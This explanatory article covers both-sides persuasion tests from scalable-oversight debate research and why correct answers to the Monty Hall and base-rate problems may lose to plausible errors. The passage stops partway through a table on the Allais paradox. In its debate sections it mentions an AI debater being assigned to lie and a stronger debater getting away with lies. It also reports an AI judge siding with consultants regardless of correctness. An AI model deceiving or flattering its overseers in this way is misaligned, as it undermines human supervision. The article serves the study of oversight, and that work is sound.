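# Counterintuitive truths that lose to false answers in both-sides persuasion tests

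## What a both-sides persuasion test is and how it is scored

A both-sides persuasion test is a way to check a claim that the judge cannot verify directly. The tester gives the claim to one advocate and its rival to another, equally able one, and both argue before the judge. The claim earns credit only if its case is more persuasive than the rival's. Advocates and judges can be people or AI models. The test is meant to catch arguments that would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion.

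Much of the work on such tests comes from AI safety research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Counterintuitive truths, which are correct answers that most judges reject before hearing any argument, cause problems for the test. A counterintuitive truth usually competes with a plausible error, the wrong answer that most judges find natural.

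### Why being persuaded may prove nothing

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recalled reading a book by the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding it obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth by reading other cranks, whose theories all seemed practically proven even though they contradicted one another. Since at least some of them had to be wrong, Alexander's sense of conviction was no guide to the truth about ancient history, so Alexander went back to believing the professors.

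The reasoning comes down to one ratio, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

P(persuaded | claim true) / P(persuaded | claim false)

Under Bayes' rule, a judge who is persuaded should multiply their prior odds on the claim by the share of judges the advocate persuades when the claim is true, divided by the share persuaded when it is false. For example, judges might start at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the advocate persuades 60 percent of them whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and a persuaded judge should stay at 20 percent. If the advocate persuades 60 percent when the claim is true but only 20 percent when it is false, the ratio is 3 and a persuaded judge should move to about 43 percent. If the advocate persuades 30 percent when the claim is true and 60 percent when it is false, the ratio is 0.5 and a persuaded judge should drop to about 11 percent.

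The ratio may be very close to 1 for a hired advocate. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable in *The Bottom Line*, two sealed boxes are up for auction, one of them holding a diamond, and a clever arguer works for whichever owner bids more. The arguer writes the conclusion at the bottom of the page, then fills in the favourable signs above it. If the owners know nothing about the contents, the conclusion is evidence only of which owner bid more. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objected that a convincing case takes work, and that an ordinary advocate cannot produce one for many false claims. A convincing case is therefore still some evidence that the claim is true.

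That objection seems right, so the dispute is now about how much harder the false case is to make, for these advocates and these judges. A both-sides test is meant to measure this by having someone argue the opposite case. On an open question, the tester cannot observe how well the claim's advocate would have done if the claim were false, so the tester uses the success of the rival claim's advocate as a substitute.

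### Two designs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. Each agent tries only to win. In the original proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. A both-sides test assigns the answers, as Irving and his co-authors did in their experiment, where they made one agent honest and the other a liar.

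In the second design, each judge hears only one side. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In a consultancy, a judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer, which has a 50 percent chance of being correct. A both-sides test requires the tester to run one consultancy for each answer, ideally with matched groups of judges, and compare the two. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran such a pair for every question in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

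Testing both sides matters because some judges agree with whoever is arguing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72 percent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Agreement from that judge is weak evidence that an answer is true, so the useful measure is how much more often it agrees with true answers than with false ones.

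Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, turned this into a formula, the agent score difference:

log P(judge believes the true answer after hearing it argued) − log P(judge believes the false answer after hearing it argued)

In one example, the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, a difference of about 0.29 in natural log probability in the truth's favour. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate hearings. If only right and wrong verdicts counted, this judge would score 50 percent, no better than chance, because it backs the truth in one hearing and the error in the other. The paired comparison still detects the truth's advantage. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the two hearings become a single transcript and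 the distinction disappears.

Paired consultancies lack rebuttal. Arnesen and his co-authors built a halfway case, double consultancy, in which one judge reads speeches for both answers but neither advocate sees the other's. Any difference in results between double consultancy and a full debate shows how much the replies contribute. Replies probably weaken the case for a false answer that has a findable flaw. They may also weaken the case for a counterintuitive truth, because the opposing advocate can state the objection the judge already had.

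### What the tester has to keep equal

Irving and his co-authors warned that a debater who is much stronger than the opponent may get away with lies that the opponent cannot refute, and their remedy was to have the same model play both parts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.5 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The control is good but imperfect. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs, so the same model may argue one side better than the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a related point about consultancy, which can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

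Length is easier to control. Carro and her co-authors limited each debater to three turns of 100 words. Michael and his co-authors allowed 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation, and doubled both limits for a lone consultant so that judges in either format could read the same amount per round. They also hid how long each debater took to write, since the dishonest one often needed more time and the judge could have used that as a clue. Both of their debaters could read the whole short story in dispute, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted, which the software marked as verbatim.

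Speaking order can affect the result too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports an advantage for whoever speaks second. Testers can have both sides write at once, or show each exchange in both orders. Irving and his co-authors also suggested a handicap like komi, the extra points the second player receives in Go.

All these controls equalise the advocates, not the answers. Arnesen and his co-authors had every question debated twice, with the debaters switching sides, because some positions are easier to defend than others and they wanted to rank the debaters without that affecting the results. A both-sides persuasion test instead controls for differences between the debaters and treats any remaining difference in how easy the answers are to defend as a sign of which one is true.

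### Three scores that can disagree

"Persuades better" has at least three readings.

- The final verdict is the share of judges who hold each answer after the arguments.
- The conversion rate is the share of judges an argument moved, out of those who began on the other side.
- The net flow is the number of judges who moved to an answer minus the number who left it.

A hypothetical panel shows how the final verdict can differ from the direction in which judges change their minds. Of 100 judges, 90 start out believing the false answer and 10 the true one. The true argument persuades 36 of the 90, and the false argument persuades none of the 10. The truth still loses the final verdict 46 to 54, although every judge who switched sides switched to the truth. The table shows two more outcomes for the same panel.

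| What happens | Final verdict, truth to error | Conversion to truth | Conversion to error | Net flow to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True case moves 36 of 90, false case moves 0 of 10 | 46 to 54 | 40% | 0% | +36 |
| True case moves 9 of 90, false case moves 5 of 10 | 14 to 86 | 10% | 50% | +4 |
| One judge in ten on each side switches at random | 18 to 82 | 10% | 10% | +8 |

The final verdict reflects both the judge's starting opinion and the effect of the arguments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the same point with a baseline in which the judge hears no arguments, so the score favours whichever answer the judge already believed. In the invented panel, the truth starts 80 points behind, and even an excellent argument can fail to close the gap.

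Net flow has a subtler fault, which the last row shows. No judge in that row was persuaded, yet the net flow is still toward the truth, because 90 judges could switch to the true answer and only 10 could switch away from it. Any answer that starts with few supporters has this advantage, including a surprising false one.

The conversion rate corrects for how many judges start on each side, and it is probably the closest of the three to what the test is meant to measure. But the 10 judges who start with the truth may already have known the solution from meeting the problem before, in which case we learn little about how persuasive the false argument is when they keep their answer. Ten judges is also a small sample. A false argument that could persuade a fifth of such judges would still persuade none of the ten about one time in nine.

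Experimenters can ease both numerical problems by choosing who judges. Carro and her co-authors arranged for roughly half their judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with an incorrect one, to measure movement in both directions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports moves from false to true separately from moves from true to false, both for judges who started with mainstream views on COVID-19 and for those who started sceptical.

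### Two kinds of mistake, and the assumption behind the test

A false rejection occurs when a true claim fails the test, and a false acceptance occurs when a false claim passes. If exactly one of the two answers is true and the false one wins outright, the tester makes both mistakes. If the two tie, neither gets credit, so the tester makes only a false rejection. If both answers are false and one wins, the tester makes only a false acceptance.

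Which mistake is worse depends on the setting. Alexander thought most people are wise to reject strong arguments for strange conclusions, since otherwise anyone could talk them into anything. But he also granted that the people who never learn to do this are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

The test keeps both mistakes rare only if truth gives its advocate an advantage. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that is stronger in the hands of the side that is right, at least under ideal conditions. Most AI researchers start from the central claim of the 2018 debate paper by Irving and his co-authors, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They said that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

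The paper's first evidence came from a game with handwritten digits. An honest agent and a liar took turns revealing pixels of an image to a judge program that saw only those pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When the two agents chose the six pixels, each having committed to an answer in advance, the honest agent won 88.9 percent of games. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, offered the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. It also noted that some digits make better lies than others. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 4 was a 9.

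The claim concerns refuting, but nobody refutes anything in paired consultancies, so that design has to assume that a true case is more persuasive even when it stands alone. Recent evidence for this assumption is not very encouraging. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue assigned answers to reasoning questions and found that truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Even for debate, Irving and his co-authors worried about a judge who already believes the false answer when the liar opens with it. The honest debater may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

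The substitution made at the start can go wrong. Suppose the advocate of a surprising claim would persuade 30 of 100 judges if the claim were true and only 5 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a judge who is persuaded has good reason to raise the odds of the claim sixfold. But if the claim is true and the advocate of its natural-sounding rival still persuades 50 of 100, the tester compares 30 with 50 and rejects the claim. The test depends on the true answer persuading more judges than its rival, and a surprising truth may not do so. The Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle whose correct answer most people reject at first, is the obvious place to look for an example.

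## Why the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem is hard to argue

The Monty Hall problem is named after the host of the American game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and there is a goat behind each of the other two. The contestant picks a door, say door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must then open one of the other doors and reveal a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. Suppose he opens door 3. He must now offer the contestant the chance to switch to door 2.

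The car is behind door 2 with probability 2/3, so switching doubles the contestant's chance of winning, but most people think that switching makes no difference.

### Two ways to get 2/3

In 600 games where the contestant picks door 1, the car is behind each door about 200 times. When it is behind door 1, the host can open either of the other doors, and he opens door 3 in about 100 games. When it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3 in all 200 or so games. When it is behind door 3, he never opens that door. So the host opens door 3 in about 300 games, and the car is behind door 2 in about 200 of them.

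Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Each door's starting probability of 1/3 is multiplied by the chance that the host would open door 3 if the car were there:

P(car behind 2 | host opens 3) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0) = 2/3

Doors 1 and 2 are at first equally likely to hide the car, but the host is twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1. This gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of switching.

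### The case for one half

*Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991), a *New York Times* article, quotes the usual argument for the wrong answer from a letter by Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor. Sachs wrote that once the host shows that one door is a loser, each remaining door has a probability of 1/2 because neither "has any reason to be more likely."

A careful advocate of the 50/50 answer could make a fuller argument. Doors 1 and 2 were equally likely to hide the car at the start. At least one unchosen door always hides a goat, so the host could show one wherever the car was, and the advocate can claim that his doing so favours neither door. On this argument, the contestant has learned only that the car is not behind door 3, so doors 1 and 2 are still equally likely.

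Nearly all of this is true, but the advocate makes the mistake of using one description of the evidence to keep doors 1 and 2 equally likely and another to rule out door 3. The first, "the host showed a goat", was certain in advance, so it favours neither door, but it doesn't rule out door 3. The second, "the host opened door 3 and showed a goat", does rule out door 3, but it was not certain in advance, and it was twice as likely with the car behind door 2 as with the car behind door 1.

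In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, the philosophers Fallis and Lewis found the same mistake in a three-step procedure from a TED-Ed video about another puzzle. The solver gives each possibility a starting probability, crosses out whatever the evidence rules out, and scales up the rest until they add to 1. This procedure omits multiplying each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true. It still works whenever the surviving possibilities make the evidence equally likely, which is probably one reason people trust it.

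Explaining the host's rules may not be enough to correct the mistake. *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* attributes wrong answers to a failure to see what the likelihoods imply, rather than to ignorance of them. A judge could therefore agree that the host has no choice about which door to open when the car is behind door 2 and still see no reason to switch.

### A host who opens a door at random

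Now change one rule. The host opens one of the two unchosen doors at random, and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3. In 600 games, he opens door 3 in about 100 of the 200 with the car behind door 1, and in about 100 of the 200 with the car behind door 2. He also reveals the car in about 200 games, but those drop out because the contestant has seen a goat. That leaves 100 games against 100, and Bayes' rule agrees:

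P(car behind 2 | host opens 3, goat) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0) = 1/2

The natural answer to the Monty Hall problem, that switching makes no difference, is wrong if the host always opens an unchosen door with a goat behind it. It is right if he opens one of the two unchosen doors at random and happens to reveal a goat. The two games can look identical on stage, because in both the contestant may pick door 1, see a goat behind door 3 and get an offer to switch.

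This makes the random host a useful check on arguments for switching, and one popular argument fails it. In *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*, Weiner correctly worked out that switching wins half the time against a random host. Later on the same page, Weiner explained the standard answer by saying that the first door starts with a 1/3 chance and that the host can open doors but cannot move prizes, so nothing he does can change the 1/3. A random host cannot move prizes either, so the same explanation would give 2/3 for the game in which Weiner had just found 1/2.

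The best-known aid to intuition has the same problem. Suppose there are a million doors, and the host opens all of them except the contestant's and number 777,777. Almost anyone would switch. But if the host had opened the doors blindly and happened to miss the car, the two remaining doors would be equally likely to hide it, since each had a one-in-a-million chance at the start. The example would probably still persuade people to switch. In Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong*, the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse says that people usually believe the answer at this point, though the example "doesn't quite get at the mathematical issue."

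### Three bad arguments for the right answer

Fallis and Lewis collected three common arguments for switching doors, drawing on more than two dozen books, papers, videos and websites, and argued that all three are invalid.

- **Concentration.** The host was not allowed to open door 1, so the contestant has learned nothing about it. It keeps its 1/3, and the other 2/3 is now concentrated on door 2.
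- **Strengthened concentration.** The contestant knew in advance that the host would reveal a goat, so seeing him do it changes nothing about door 1.
- **Swap.** Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which happens two times in three, so the contestant should switch.

The random-host game refutes only the first argument. The other two depend on the host always revealing a goat, so Fallis and Lewis used two more games in which he does. In one, door 2 has a stiff latch and a lazy host opens it only when he has to. In the other, the car is behind doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15. For 600 games in which the contestant picks door 1, the table shows the number in which the host opens door 3 and reveals a goat.

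| Game | Car behind door 1 | Car behind door 2 | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 200 | 2/3 |
| Random host | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |
| Lazy host | 200 | 200 | 1/2 |
| Unequal doors | 100 | 80 | 4/9 |

In the last two games, a contestant who always switches from door 1 still wins two times in three overall. But the contestant decides after the host has opened door 3, when switching has no advantage in one game and is a mistake in the other.

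Fallis and Lewis argued that the gap in these arguments is large and that the intended audience is very unlikely to have filled it. They were answering the objection that the arguments are only incomplete, because everyone takes the standard rules for granted. Their answer seems a little harsh as a criticism of the swap argument. They showed that it becomes sound once someone adds that doors 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so that if switching is right after the host opens one, it is right after he opens the other. The concentration arguments are harder to repair, because the step they leave unexplained is the one the doubter questions.

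In a both-sides persuasion test, a judge can accept the truth for a reason that would have misled them in a slightly different game. If the honest advocate argues that "your first door keeps its 1/3," the opponent can fairly object that this argument fails when the host opens a door at random and happens to reveal a goat. The honest advocate then has to argue from the likelihoods, which are harder to explain.

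### Ten thousand letters

Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct answer in September 1990 in her column for *Parade* magazine, which billed her as holding the record for the highest IQ. According to Tierney, she estimated that she received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing, and nearly 1,000 of the critical ones were signed with PhDs. By her count, which Weiner reproduced, 92 percent of letters from the general public and 65 percent of letters from universities disagreed with her answer.

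The letters show that many trained people still believed the wrong answer after reading an argument for the right one. These percentages don't measure how many readers she failed to persuade, because people who agree with a columnist have little reason to write in.

Vos Savant also had several chances to make her case, which Posner (1991) describes in *Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy*. In her first column, she asked readers to imagine a million doors. In December, she compared the game to a shell game and printed a grid of the possible outcomes. In February 1991, she published more letters, including one from a reader shocked that she still could not see her mistake after at least three mathematicians had corrected her. She then imagined a visitor from a UFO who arrives when two doors are left and picks one at random. The visitor has an even chance of finding the car, but the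 contestant can do better because he saw what the host did. Finally, she asked the nation's mathematics teachers to have their classes play the game 400 times.

Some of her explanations assumed the point they needed to prove, a flaw that Fallis and Lewis later described. In the shell game version, she told readers that they learn nothing about the shell under their finger when an empty shell is lifted. That is true under the standard rules, but it needs proof.

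Few of vos Savant's critics raised a better objection, which was that the question as printed did not say that the host must always open a losing door and offer a switch. Monty Hall demonstrated this loophole to Tierney at his dining table. Under the standard rules, Tierney won four cars in ten games by staying and eight in ten by switching. Hall then began offering the switch only when the first pick was right, and Tierney lost eight games in a row. Vos Savant told Tierney that she would not have minded this objection, but that her critics "never got beyond their first mistaken impression." A persuasion test that uses the problem should state the rules in full, because otherwise the supposedly false answer may be defensible.

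Many of the academic critics eventually accepted her answer. Sachs was one of the few who wrote to say so.

### How Paul Erdős changed his mind

The most famous doubter was Paul Erdős, a leading twentieth-century mathematician and an expert in probability. In the popular version of the story, told in Behavioral Scientist's *Why You Should Always Switch*, only repeated simulation convinced him. His friend Andrew Vazsonyi, who was there, gave a slightly different account.

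Vazsonyi (1999), in *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist*, recalled mentioning the puzzle to Erdős during a visit in 1995 and expecting to move on to the next subject. Erdős said it was impossible and that switching should make no difference. Vazsonyi showed him a decision tree, a diagram used to calculate the probability of each sequence of events, but Erdős was unmoved and wanted a straightforward explanation. An hour later he came back irritated, asking why Vazsonyi would not tell him the reason to switch. Vazsonyi had no reason to give, so he ran a computer simulation 100,000 times, and switching won about two-thirds of the games. Erdős objected that he still did not understand why, but he was "reluctantly convinced." A few days later he telephoned to say that he now understood, because the mathematician Ron Graham had explained the reasoning to him, though Vazsonyi could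 not follow Graham's explanation.

The simulation changed what Erdős believed, but he understood the reason only after Graham's explanation. The decision tree had failed to convince him, even though it was correct and he could certainly have checked the arithmetic. Part of the trouble may have been its advocate, Vazsonyi, who admitted in *Which Door has the Cadillac?* (2003) that he had no real insight into the problem at the time and had just trusted the tree.

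In *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, Vazsonyi wrote that he had seen verbal arguments convince many people, some to switch and some not to, but had never seen one explanation that convinced many. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that verbal arguments can persuade people of either answer.

### What the experiments measured

Lee and Burns (2015), in *Convincing people of the Monty Hall Dilemma answer*, tested how well different explanations of the correct answer persuade people. They excluded students who already knew the problem or solved it at the first attempt, so all 120 participants started with the wrong answer. Each student then received a two-sentence statement of the answer, the same statement with a diagram of the three possible car positions, or the statement after 50 simulated games. On a scale from 1 (completely unconvinced) to 5 (completely convinced),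 the average rating was 2.18 for the statement alone, 2.80 with the diagram and 3.33 after the games.

Among students who saw only the statement, those with better number skills were less convinced, with a correlation of −0.41. Lee and Burns suggested that such people set the problem up wrongly, reason correctly from there, and have good reason to trust their calculations. That would fit the letters from mathematicians. The negative relationship did not appear in the simulation group, so number skills need not be an obstacle when people see the right kind of evidence.

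In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem* (2003), Krauss and Wang tested whether people could find and justify the answer themselves. They changed four things about the presentation. According to Kemmann's *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang (2003)* (2024), the guided version had participants take the host's point of view, left out which door he opened, led them through the possible arrangements, and asked in how many of them each choice would win. Only 3 percent of the control group gave a correct justification, compared with 38 percent of the guided group. A justification counted as correct only if the participant reported the 2/3 probability and derived it comprehensibly.

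The size of that improvement is uncertain. A small replication by John Wilcox, with 19 usable participants, found no correct justifications in either group. Kemmann's own replication, with 75 usable participants, found a smaller improvement than the original study. Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages, was 0.54, compared with 0.98 in the original. The result was barely statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.045). Guidance probably helps, but even in the original study most of the guided group could not justify the answer.

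Playing the game repeatedly teaches people less than one might expect. Lee and Burns cite an earlier study in which 50 rounds raised the switching rate from 12 to 55 percent. In *Dissecting the Monty Hall Anomaly*, James, Friedman and colleagues (2018) paid 77 students to play 30 rounds each and showed them the result after every round. Students switched in 44.6 percent of rounds of the original game. The researchers estimated that the typical player of that game would switch about 50 percent of the time in the long run.

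People can learn to switch much faster when there is no story to reason about. In *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas* (2018), Watzek, Whitham and colleagues gave a computer version with coloured circles and almost no instructions to students, who soon switched most of the time. The students then read the ordinary puzzle, as did a control group that had done unrelated tasks. Among those new to the puzzle, only about one in five in each group chose to switch. In *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* (2003), however, practice with a card game did lead people to switch in the puzzle, though it did not improve their understanding of the probabilities.

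### Three difficulties at once

The Monty Hall problem combines three features that don't always occur together: a surprising conclusion, a reason that is hard to see, and a rival answer with a short, familiar reason.

People can accept an answer even when the reason for it is hard to understand. Vazsonyi pointed out that people readily accept that a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 feet has a hypotenuse of 5 feet. Hardly anyone can prove it, but nobody gets upset, because the answer does not conflict with anything they believe.

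A surprising conclusion need not be hard to argue either. At least two people in London have the same number of hairs on their heads, because London has millions of inhabitants and no head has anywhere near a million hairs. The proof takes one sentence and uses only ideas the listener already accepts, even though the conclusion may sound like something nobody could know.

The familiar reason for the false answer, that the two remaining closed doors look equally likely, may be the biggest obstacle to arguing for the correct one. James and his co-authors tested a version in which the host opened no door and offered the contestant both of the other doors in exchange for the first. The odds were the same as in the original, but students switched in 91.7 percent of rounds. This version never left the contestant with two closed doors that looked equally likely. It also made the reason for switching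 much easier to see, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

None of these experiments showed the same judges matched arguments for both answers. Lee and Burns came closest, but they argued only for switching. The claim that the correct answer would lose a both-sides persuasion test is therefore an inference from the history and from studies that tested only one side.

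It seems reasonable to infer that the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem, switching doors, would lose the final verdict, at least when the arguments are short. Across 13 earlier studies that Watzek and colleagues cite, an average of 85.5 percent of participants stayed with their first door, so far more judges would start with the wrong answer than the right one. The conversion rate is much harder to predict, because few people believe the correct answer unless they have met the problem before, and none of these researchers tried to talk such people out of it. Tierney reported that some critics came to accept switching and none changed their minds in the other direction, so the correct answer might well have the higher conversion rate if the judges had months to think and could run simulations. Measuring this would take an experiment that gives people the case for each answer, as psychologists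 have done with other problems.

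## What happened when people were given both arguments on base rates and rules of choice

A base rate is how common something is in the relevant population, apart from any evidence about the specific case. In base-rate problems, people judge how likely that thing is given some evidence, and they often give the base rate too little weight or ignore it. Psychologists have given people arguments for and against the standard answers to these problems, and economists and psychologists have done the same with a disputed rule for choosing between gambles. These experiments are both-sides persuasion tests, though they aren't called that.

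### A positive test for a rare disease

One person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test for it comes back positive for everyone who has the disease and for 5 percent of people who don't. A doctor tests someone picked at random, knows nothing else about them, and gets a positive result. How likely is it that this person has the disease?

Bayes' theorem gives about 2 percent:

P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.02

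The positive result is strong evidence because it is 20 times as likely for someone who has the disease as for someone who doesn't. But the odds of having the disease started at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 20 only brings them to 20 to 999.

Counting people gives the same answer with less effort. Out of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive. Of the other 999, about 50 also test positive. So only 1 of the roughly 51 people who test positive has the disease.

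The plausible wrong answer is 95 percent. Its advocate can argue that the test never misses a case and is wrong about only 5 percent of healthy people, so a positive result must be right 95 percent of the time. The advocate can add that the base rate describes people in general, whereas this person has a test result. The facts about the test are correct, but the advocate confuses the share of healthy people who test positive (5 percent) with the share of positive results that come from healthy people (about 98 percent).

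The same argument gives the right answer if half the population has the disease. Testing 1,000 people would then give 500 positive results from the sick and 25 from the healthy, so a positive result would mean a 95 percent chance of disease. Similarly, the natural answer to the Monty Hall problem is right if the host opens a door at random. The error may seem so natural partly because doctors usually test people they have reason to suspect are ill.

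### How much counting helps

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys gave a version of this problem to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School. Only 18 percent of them gave the standard answer, and the most common answer was 95 percent. David Eddy reported in 1982 that about 5 percent of doctors correctly answered a similar problem about breast cancer.

Rewriting the problem as counts of people can change the results a great deal. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) found that 76 percent of participants solved the medical problem when it was written as counts, and 92 percent in the best condition. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) tried 15 different problems and found a smaller improvement, from 16 percent correct with probabilities to 46 percent with counts. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined results from 35 articles and estimated that 4 percent of people succeed with probabilities and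 24 percent with counts. Pictures and simpler wording helped with both formats.

Researchers call counts of this kind natural frequencies. They probably help because the base rate is already built into them. Someone told that 1 sick person and 50 healthy people test positive cannot easily ignore the rarity of the disease, because it is why most of the positive results come from healthy people. When the same information is given as "0.1 percent", "100 percent" and "5 percent", the reader has to work out how to use the first number, the base rate, and can leave it out.

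People in these studies solved the problems on their own, so the results don't measure persuasion. They do suggest that the strength of the true case depends heavily on how the advocate explains it. Against "the test is 95 percent accurate", an honest advocate probably has a much better chance with counts of people than with Bayes' theorem. A tester who sees the truth lose should therefore check whether its advocate found the best explanation. Still, by McDowell and Jacobs' estimate, three-quarters of people don't reach the right answer even when they are given the counts.

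### Arguments for and against the standard answer

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West wanted to know whether people who give non-standard answers are making mistakes or following some other reasonable rule. They relied on what they called the understanding/acceptance principle, an idea from a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. According to Hitchcock (2000), in *Who Is Rational?*, the principle is that the better people understand a correct rule of reasoning, the more readily they accept it. If that is right, people who read arguments for two competing rules should tend to move toward the correct one.

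Stanovich and West used almost the same assumption as a both-sides persuasion test to judge the rules that psychologists apply to people's answers. They counted it in the standard answer's favour if arguments moved people toward it, and considered that answer more doubtful if arguments did not.

In experiments published in 1999, students read arguments for and against the standard answers to a range of well-known problems. On most of the problems, more students switched to the standard answer than away from it. The main exceptions were some noncausal base-rate problems, in which the base rate has no obvious causal connection to the outcome. These included the disease problem above, with AIDS as the disease, and a problem about a taxicab in a hit-and-run accident. The explanation did not produce a strong shift toward the answer from Bayes' theorem on either problem, and on one base-rate task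 more people switched away from the standard answer than toward it after reading both arguments.

If 2 percent is the right answer to the disease problem, as it seems to be, this is close to a real case of false rejection. The students were given an argument for the right answer, and it did not clearly beat the argument for the wrong one.

The students' test scores made the result more puzzling. On eight other reasoning tasks, students with higher scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, gave the standard answer more often, with correlations of about 0.17 to 0.47 in size. But on the AIDS problem, students who answered above 90 percent had higher cognitive ability than those who answered below 10 percent. Lee and Burns found something similar with number skills and the Monty Hall problem. Hitchcock wrote that better reasoners ignored noncausal base rates "for reasons Stanovich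 does not satisfactorily explain."

Another of Stanovich and West's tasks suggests that an honest advocate would have trouble convincing people that base rates matter. Students imagined they were doctors seeing a patient with a red rash on his fingers, and picked the information they would need to diagnose a made-up disease called Digirosa. Bayes' theorem requires three items: how common Digirosa is, how often people with it have the rash, and how often people without it have the rash. Only 13.4 percent of students picked exactly those three. While 96 percent wanted to know how often people with Digirosa have the rash, only 41.5 percent asked how common the disease is. Students who asked how often people without the disease have the rash had higher SAT scores than those who didn't ask, but students who asked how common the disease is did not score higher than those who left it out.

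So an advocate for the 2 percent answer may have to persuade most judges that the base rate matters before doing any arithmetic. The advocate for 95 percent can skip this step because the judges already accept all the premises of that argument.

The scores are limited evidence of how well people reasoned, because a right answer can come from bad reasoning. Okasha (2000), in *Bayes, Levi, and the taxicabs*, objected that people's answers to the taxicab problem do not reveal whether they reasoned according to Bayes' theorem. For example, Stanovich and West counted any answer below 10 percent on the AIDS problem as Bayesian, so a student who ignored the test and repeated the base rate of 0.1 percent would have counted too. Some low scorers who seemed to get the problem right may not have understood it.

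### When both advocates are wrong

Thompson and Schumann (1987) gave undergraduates, acting as jurors, two arguments about a piece of matching evidence. Both arguments were fallacies.

Suppose the criminal has a physical feature that 2 percent of people share, and the defendant has it too. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that the defendant is 98 percent likely to be guilty because an innocent person would have only a 2 percent chance of matching. This is the same mistake as the 95 percent answer to the disease problem. The defence attorney's fallacy is to conclude that the match is practically worthless as evidence because the defendant is only one of 20,000 people with the feature in a city of a million.

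If the guilty person is certain to match, a match multiplies the odds of guilt by 50. If the other evidence made a defendant 10 percent likely to be guilty, the match raises that to about 85 percent. A defendant with no other evidence against them remains very unlikely to be guilty. The prosecutor leaves out the other evidence, and the defence attorney treats everyone in the city who matches as an equally good suspect.

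Most of Thompson and Schumann's participants missed the error in at least one of the arguments and made judgments in line with the fallacies. Overall, participants gave the matching evidence less weight than Bayes' theorem calls for.

A test between these two arguments could only end in a tie or in people accepting a false answer, because nobody argued for the correct analysis. Real disputes may often be like this, since each side has a reason to offer the interpretation that helps it most, and the truth may help neither side as much. The tester therefore has to choose the rival claims carefully as well as match the advocates.

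### Savage's rule and Allais's objection

Stanovich and West took their principle from an experiment on a rule of choice, so its participants were deciding what they wanted rather than working out a fact.

Expected utility theory is a rule for choosing between gambles. A person gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it, then multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and picks the gamble with the highest total. The American statistician Leonard Savage defended a related rule called the sure-thing principle. If two options lead to the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them.

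In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais came up with a pair of choices that puts pressure on this rule. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the prizes in millions of francs. With 100 numbered tickets, of which one is drawn at random, the choices look like this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, riskier | 0 | 500 | 100 |
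| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
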